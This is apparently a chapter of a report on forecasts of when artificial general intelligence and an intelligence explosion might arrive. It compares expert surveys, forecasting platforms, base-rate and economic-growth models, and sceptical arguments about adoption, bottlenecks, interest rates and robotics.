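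METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024, or three times the earlier pace. Answers to this question are relatively easy to compare with later measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the median expert's estimate as 20% and the median superforecaster's as 8%. Forecasters gave 18% for scenarios in which AI beats human researchers at projects lasting a month.

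Fifteen months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and said a tripling would not surprise it. A tripling at one company would not settle the question, because the pace would have to last for two years and METR measured from March 2024, not 2018. Still, the event now looks less remote than the one-in-twelve chance the superforecasters gave it. The pilot also had only eight experts, so the median lies between the fourth and fifth answers, and replacing one person could move it a long way.

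### From the 2022 tournament to the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs larger exercises that include superforecasters, who usually have no special knowledge of AI. Its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 specialists in existential risk more generally. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% from the AI experts. The superforecasters also gave transformative AI very little chance of arriving by 2070.

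The institute has also shown that wording can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. When it asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways, their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. They gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison. Specialists are more used to numbers, so wording may affect them less.

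Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commercial system counts as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

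The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047, whereas superforecasters in 2022 were more sceptical than experts. The two groups of superforecasters answered different questions, so their answers can't show how much any individual's view has changed.

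AGI as LEAP defines it is easier to reach than HLMI because it excludes physical work and can cost more than a person. Yet LEAP's experts gave AGI a later date than AI Impacts' respondents had given HLMI in a survey more than a year earlier. The choice of respondents and the wording of the question seem to affect the forecasts here more than the milestone's difficulty does.

LEAP tracks the same people over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its panelists forecast where AI would stand by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, experts raised their average forecast from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring, experts on average gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters 8.5%. The question was not about an intelligence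 explosion, but one that began in the next few years would presumably put AI near the top of the scale by 2040.

### From a conditional to an overall median

The often-quoted expert median of 2050 for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the experts gave a 20% chance that it won't. The overall chance of AGI by a given year is therefore 0.8 times the conditional chance, which gives 40% by 2050.

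| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. The institute puts the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between them. If the conditional chance rises steadily over those 15 years, the overall median is about 2057, seven years later than the published date of 2050.

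This estimate is rough because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, so together they may not match any panelist's views. Suppose one panelist gives AGI a 95% chance with a conditional median of 2035, another gives 80% and 2060, and a third gives 40% and 2050. The medians of their answers are 80% and 2050, the same as the panel's. But the first panelist's overall median is soon after 2035, the second's is well after 2060, and the third has none before 2100 because she gives AGI less than a 50% chance. The middle of the three is therefore after 2060, later than the estimate of 2057. With different answers, the estimate could be too late instead of too early. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating each panelist's overall median before combining them.

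The panelists were forecasting whether more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which isn't exactly a forecast of AGI either. If people argue about whether a system qualifies, agreement could come years after AGI arrives, and the panel's dates would then be too late as forecasts of the capability itself.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that, in an earlier question, the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and had then reported the answers as probabilities. But a panelist who is sure that 23% of her colleagues will call progress rapid thinks there is no chance that most of them will. The blogger titotal, who had also criticised the AI 2027 model, helped to get the reporting changed. According to *Introducing LEAP*,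 the institute now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The objection doesn't apply to the AGI question, which did ask for a probability.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast an event and change the forecast at any time. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and had moved to 2031 by 2025. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 in 2023. The two 2023 forecasts were fairly close to each other and to AI Impacts' date of 2047 for HLMI.

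Users of a forecasting platform can respond to news within hours, whereas researchers answer a survey once and their answers may take almost two years to appear. But users choose which questions to answer, so people who already find short timelines plausible may be more likely to answer questions about AGI. Users can also see each other's forecasts, which makes their answers less independent than survey responses.

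### How accurate have these forecasts been?

A few of the shorter-range predictions can already be compared with events. In the spring 2026 round, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. More than 80% of the rise expected for the year had therefore occurred within three weeks of the survey's opening. Naam later gave a figure of four hours, which would already exceed both medians.

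The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend. Going from 3.4 to eight hours would take only 1.2 more doublings, yet the experts allowed at least three years for it. Either they expected progress to slow sharply almost at once, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

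The 80% horizon may already be close to eight hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon was about a working week in September 2026, its 80% horizon is nearly eight hours. This estimate is rough because both 50% horizons are uncertain. Even if the 80% horizon doubled only every seven months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

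AI Impacts' respondents seem to have made a bigger mistake about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. Even if they had expected a bestseller immediately, their 50% date for publishable theorems would have been 2043 or later. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Unless almost none of them are publishable, the respondents' date was at least 17 years too late.

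An event that comes before its 50% date doesn't prove a forecast wrong, because a wide distribution allows for early arrival. Several surprises in the same direction are harder to explain this way. The tournament's superforecasters had also expected the most expensive training run to cost far less than it did. But these cases all involve things that a company can improve by spending more or that a computer can check, and forecasters may do better on other kinds of work. There are also signs that researchers were too optimistic in 2016. AI Impacts asked about 18 of the same tasks in each survey, and for 15 of them researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than researchers had in 2016.

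Forecasts also differ too much for most of them to be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues on the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

### Who answers, and how much thought they give it

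The choice of respondents can determine a survey's result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents in Müller and Bostrom's well-known survey were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees are likely to think the subject is worth working on now.

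A more recent survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expect the same of theirs. The staff may know more, since they use models that the public hasn't seen. But they also chose to join an AI company, and may own shares that would gain value if they are right.

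According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. But including more of them would hardly change the published date. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, or about two percentage points a year. If one respondent in twenty were replaced by someone certain that HLMI would arrive before 2047, the average for 2047 would rise by about 2.5 points, and the 50% date would come forward by little more than a year. The omission matters a great deal only to someone who thinks company researchers deserve much more weight than everyone else.

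Differences in willingness to reply could have a larger effect. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered what would happen if researchers who worry about AI were three times as likely to respond as those who don't. The 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction might then represent only 20% of researchers. Forecast dates could be skewed in the same way if people who expect AI soon are more willing to reply.

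AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think the bias is smaller than that. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate makes the published date too late. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

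That last figure makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominate the survey, but it also means most respondents had not thought much about the question. They spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. Grace and colleagues add that specialists often forecast their own subject badly, because expertise in a field such as AI research does not make someone a skilled forecaster.

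The answers also age quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was the only well-known reasoning model, and two months later the best time horizon in METR's series was still about an hour. A hastier poll from October 2026 gives some idea of how opinion may have changed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers and that 22% of them thought AGI already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, which puts the median at three to five years. On self-improving AI, 26% thought it already existed and 21% expected it within two years. But the sample is small, and the definition of AGI required only matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. With 22% saying AGI already exists, LEAP's panelists could also find it hard to agree on whether it has arrived.

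The main strength of the large surveys is that their thousands of respondents don't share a forecasting model. If the AI Futures Project has one important parameter wrong, all the dates from its model will be wrong in the same direction. Researchers who guess separately make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out in an average. But averaging doesn't remove errors caused by how the question is asked. If asking for a probability adds 17 years to the answer, surveying more people won't correct that.

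The researchers also read the same news, so a dramatic product launch can move all of them at once, as ChatGPT may have done in 2023. LEAP can detect this more easily because it surveys the same people repeatedly and collects their reasons. Its panelists gave their dates for AGI six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Asking them again would show whether people outside the AI Futures Project's circle find that report as persuasive as Lifland, Cotra and Christiano did.

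## Base rates, economic history and the case for dates after 2050

Many of the survey dates after 2050 came from people who spent about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. Several researchers have calculated or argued for late dates in much more detail. The simplest of these calculations uses almost no information about AI.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI was founded. Once a year she hears how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they still haven't built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks how likely she should think AGI is by 2036 and by 2100.

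### Every year as a failed attempt

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt at something will succeed. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, then takes the share of successes. If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt at AGI, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66. The chance of 16 more failures in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

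The trouble is that in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. If each month counted as an attempt, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Davidson fixes this by adding more imaginary failures at the start. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, then:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Here n is the number of failures so far. Davidson's central value for N is 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036.

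He chose N by comparing AGI with other projects. For example, he lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields set out to achieve, and half of them took more than 75 years. He considers all these comparisons weak and would accept any N from 100 to 1,000. An N of 300 means that someone in 1956 should have expected to wait about 300 years for an even chance of AGI. The estimate depends mostly on the choice of N, since 64 years without AGI only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364.

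The next table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036 depends on N and on the year the count begins. Computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around 2000, and philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols around 1650.

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
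| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The start date matters most in the top rows because a long record of failure is informative if AGI once looked fairly easy. A few extra decades of failure hardly change the estimate if AGI was always expected to take a thousand years.

Counting compute instead of years has a larger effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of the largest training run is one attempt, that the first attempt had a 1 in 60 chance of success, and that 30 had failed by 2020. If compute then doubled every two years, eight more attempts by 2036 would give an 8% chance of success (8/97). If it doubled every six months, 32 more attempts would give a 26% chance (32/121). Davidson's central estimate is 4% when he counts years, 15% when he counts compute, and 8% when he counts the work of researchers, whose numbers have grown faster in AI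 than in most fields.

He then combined the three ways of counting, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100, so even the highest estimate puts the median after 2100.

Davidson meant this as a starting point, not a forecast. He expected people to adjust it using evidence about how close AI is to AGI, which the calculation leaves out. With N at 300, six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370 by the end of 2026. The result would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020. The calculation is a good answer to anyone who thinks 70 years of failure make AGI in the next decade absurd, but by 2026 there is far better evidence for choosing a date.

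### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history offers a different kind of base rate, because growth has sped up enormously before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a series of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time, to estimates of world output over two million years. The figures here come from Hanson's May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Began to dominate |
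|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode of growth brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks.

To date the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts until it has multiplied output by about as much as an earlier one did. The hunting and farming modes imply that the change should have come in 1976 or 1996, while the much longer growth of animal brains implies 2072. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and a simpler model with four modes gave dates from 1963 to 2162. All these dates come from one data series with two or three transitions, so they provide little evidence about timing.

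Hanson's own dates moved just as widely. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he estimated that a switch to much faster growth was roughly a century and a half away. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that it might come within about 50 years. He had learned nothing new about technology in between, but he had used a different method. He based the first estimate on the supply of and demand for investment, and the second on the sequence of growth modes.

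In Hanson's model, output in the industrial era doubles every 6.3 years, but when he was writing it was doubling every 15 years. He explained the gap by saying that the world was still in a slow transition to the industrial growth rate. Growth should therefore have sped up towards 12% a year. Instead, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

### Roodman's curve to infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In its simplest form:

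growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

The economy grows at a constant percentage rate if B is 0, and its growth rate rises with its size if B is above 0. Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, as in the software growth equation when r is above 1.

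The acceleration comes from ideas, because any number of people can use the same one. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input triples, from 2 units to 6. Output rises ninefold (3 × 3), to 36.

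He also included random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, hoping that infinite output would then be possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is still only about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

World output can't become infinite, so the equation has to fail before the date it gives. The figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ is another reason for caution, because it was calculated with random shocks included but on the assumption that the equation and its fitted values are right. The equation treats innovation as a smooth flow that reaches everyone instantly. Real inventions come one at a time and take years to be adopted, so output could become enormous but never infinite. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion was followed by a collapse. He reads the result as a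 sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause if it does explode.

The pattern may already have broken. Roodman refitted the model to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell among the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution raised output more than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 have been low relative to the predictions. To follow the model's path, output would have to rise from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, or by about 11% a year, while the world economy has been growing at closer to 3%.

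*Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times that show the same slowdown. World output doubled in the 200 years to 1765, the 40 years to 1900 and the 15 years to 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years.

Population is probably a large part of the reason. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this type of curve to population data and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

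AI could restore the link, because a company that can buy AI researchers can turn output into ideas without waiting for more people to be born and raised. Economic history therefore somewhat supports the idea that growth would accelerate once AI did the research. But it doesn't help predict when that will happen, and it gives no more reason to expect it in 2047 than in 2030 or 2080.

Some economists doubt that steady growth, let alone accelerating growth, describes the modern economy. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1.5 points a year, it grows by 1.5% at first but by only 0.75% once it reaches 200. This is a good reason to expect slow growth while people do the research.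 It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over, because their data contain no period in which the number of researchers could double in a few months.

### Ten steps and a chance of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made one of the most precise arguments for a late date. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten events that must all happen for such AI to exist by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

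| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Caution about AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
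| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. No single step looks hopeless, and the sceptic's point is that people who find each step plausible forget to multiply.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each later one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A critic commenting on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that it treated too many steps as separately necessary, since very good algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and AI that had automated research could also solve the robotics problem. One of its two authors replied that they had used conditional probabilities for this reason.

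Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI automates research by the mid-2030s, and that each of the first five steps then has a 90% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is then 59%. Multiplying this by the 38% chance of avoiding all five disruptions, and by the original 20%, gives 4.5%. This one route is therefore more than ten times as likely as the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published for all routes combined. To defend their figure, they would need to argue that automated research by the mid-2030s is very unlikely, or that it would help very little with chips and robots.

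Another critic found that an error in the last five steps makes the product too low. The pair sometimes estimated the risk of derailment as if AGI already existed, for instance by including the risk that AI could help someone create a pandemic, and then applied that estimate to the years before AGI as well.

The third step, which has the lowest probability in the table at 16%, has been partly tested. In 2026, Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for agents that beat human researchers' ideas on some scored tasks. Those agents were far from human equivalents, but if the price of a given ability keeps falling at least fivefold a year, 16% looks much too low. Cheap robots and the chance of a war are as uncertain as they were in 2023.

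An intelligence explosion needs only some of the ten steps. AI could take over AI research while robots were still clumsy, and even if it cost far more than $25 an hour, because a leading company would pay much more than that for a good researcher. Sanders expects AGI to come well before transformative AGI. Someone could therefore accept the 0.4% estimate for 2043 and still expect a software explosion by 2030, but only if it left physical work largely unchanged for 13 years.

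### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because the large gains came only when they redesigned their factories around the motors.

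The figures for 2026 partly fit this view. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue reached $105 billion in August, about 0.1% of world output. If customers gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be 0.3% of output, or about what the world economy adds in five weeks of ordinary growth. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in national productivity statistics. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer doubled but careful review did not, so the organisation had not yet adapted to its tools.

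Other evidence comes from attempts to let AI run a business. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a real café and a real shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between clean tasks and messy ones like these as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

But the same revenue was $30 billion at the start of the year. If it tripled every year from August 2026, it would exceed 2% of today's world output by August 2029, and economists could then hardly miss the effect. Electric motors spread far more slowly, partly because they had to be physically delivered, while AI can be delivered over the internet.

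Slow adoption elsewhere also wouldn't stop an explosion inside an AI company. OpenAI's researchers, for example, adopted agents within months. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher while most offices still used AI to draft emails. Growth statistics would then be among the last indicators to reflect an explosion, so the absence of faster growth today is weak evidence against one.

Slow adoption could still delay an explosion, because AI companies need fast-growing revenue to pay for chips. If customers were slow to find uses for better models, growth in compute would slow too. In compute-based models, that slowdown can delay human-level AI by decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI must learn much of what it needs from use in the real world, which would slow the research itself. This direct objection to a software-driven explosion is strongest for skills that a company can't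 test on its own computers.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones makes a related argument about production. If a job needs many essential tasks, the slowest ones limit the whole. Suppose AI did 30% of the economy's work instantly and at no cost, and people moved to the other 70%. If the economy still needed all the tasks in the same proportions, output would rise by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7). Spread over 20 years, that adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. This would be a remarkable boom by recent standards, but far slower growth than doubling every few weeks.

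The argument's strength depends on how long the weak links, the tasks that still need people, last. As in Davidson's takeoff model, most of the gain comes when few such tasks are left. Past automation never came close to that stage because machines could do only certain kinds of task, but an AI that was better than people at research could work on whatever bottlenecks remained.

Jones's argument is therefore a much stronger case for slow growth during partial automation than for slow growth afterward. It also makes a sudden change at the end more likely, because an economy held back by a few hard-to-automate tasks would grow little for years, then a great deal once machines could do those tasks.

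### What interest rates imply

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, 2023) uses interest rates to infer what investors, who have money at stake, expect from AI. Someone who expects to be either very rich or dead in 30 years has little reason to save and will lend only at a high interest rate. If most investors thought transformative AI was coming soon, long-term interest rates would therefore be high even after adjusting for inflation. When the paper appeared, inflation-adjusted rates on long-term US government bonds were below 2%.

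Suppose investors see a probability p that they will be dead, or so rich that the money hardly matters, when a 30-year bond pays out. The bond is then worth 1 − p times as much to them, so its annual yield must rise by about −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Chance of transformative AI within 30 years | Increase in the interest rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 80% | 5.4 percentage points |

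On this calculation, rates below 2% are good evidence that investors as a whole did not think transformative AI was likely by the 2050s. They are much weaker evidence that investors saw less than a one-in-five chance, because that chance would raise interest rates by 0.7 points, and many other things move rates by that much.

Interest rates also reflect only what investors believe. Markets are hard to beat on questions that many people have studied, but in 2023 few bond traders had studied when advanced AI would arrive, and those who had could not see the AI companies' internal work. An investor who was sure it would arrive early could bet on that by borrowing heavily, but would have to keep paying interest until other investors agreed.

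### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. He did not expect any robot before 2050 to understand people as well as a six-year-old does.

Brooks is worth taking seriously because he puts dates on his predictions and because his caution about driverless cars held up much better than the car companies' promises. Throughout his career he has watched demonstrations fail to become products. That experience is most relevant to tasks that machines have to do reliably among people, which are also the tasks Moravec expected to take computers longest.

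An AI that designs training methods doesn't need to do any of this. Brooks could be right about the dog and the six-year-old even if AI research had been fully automated 15 years earlier. His dates would be wrong only if that research quickly produced better robots, so they would test whether an explosion in software spreads to the physical world.

### Who has changed their minds

Forecasters who already expected AI fairly soon have changed their dates most often. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short timelines became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, lost favour in the second half of 2025, and returned in early 2026, when many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

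Davidson's view has changed considerably since his 2021 calculation, which gave a probability of 8% by 2036. By November 2026 he saw definite evidence that AI progress was accelerating, though he was still unsure whether an explosion would happen. His view changed because he was using the kind of evidence that the calculation deliberately left out, not because he had found a mistake in it.

Roodman's technical paper reappeared in May 2026, still dated June 2020 and with the same median of 2047. In his later version, from December 2000, Hanson claims only that history "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. In the discussion of the ten steps, one of the two authors called forecasts above 60% for the algorithms "completely reasonable" and was open to a higher figure for fast learning. Even if both steps were certain, the combined probability would be only 1.7%, because most of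 the doubt lies in costs, robots, chips and disruption.

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to move their dates to 2027, but it gives the sceptics in this group less reason to change theirs. It measured how fast one company improves its models, while they are mostly predicting what will happen in hospitals, factories, bond markets and robotics. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would refute few of their forecasts immediately. The forecasts would look wrong if AI then did the research for several years and economic growth, robotics and interest rates all changed quickly. If little changed outside the AI companies in those years, Narayanan, Kapoor and Jones would have been right about the economy even though the explosion had come early.
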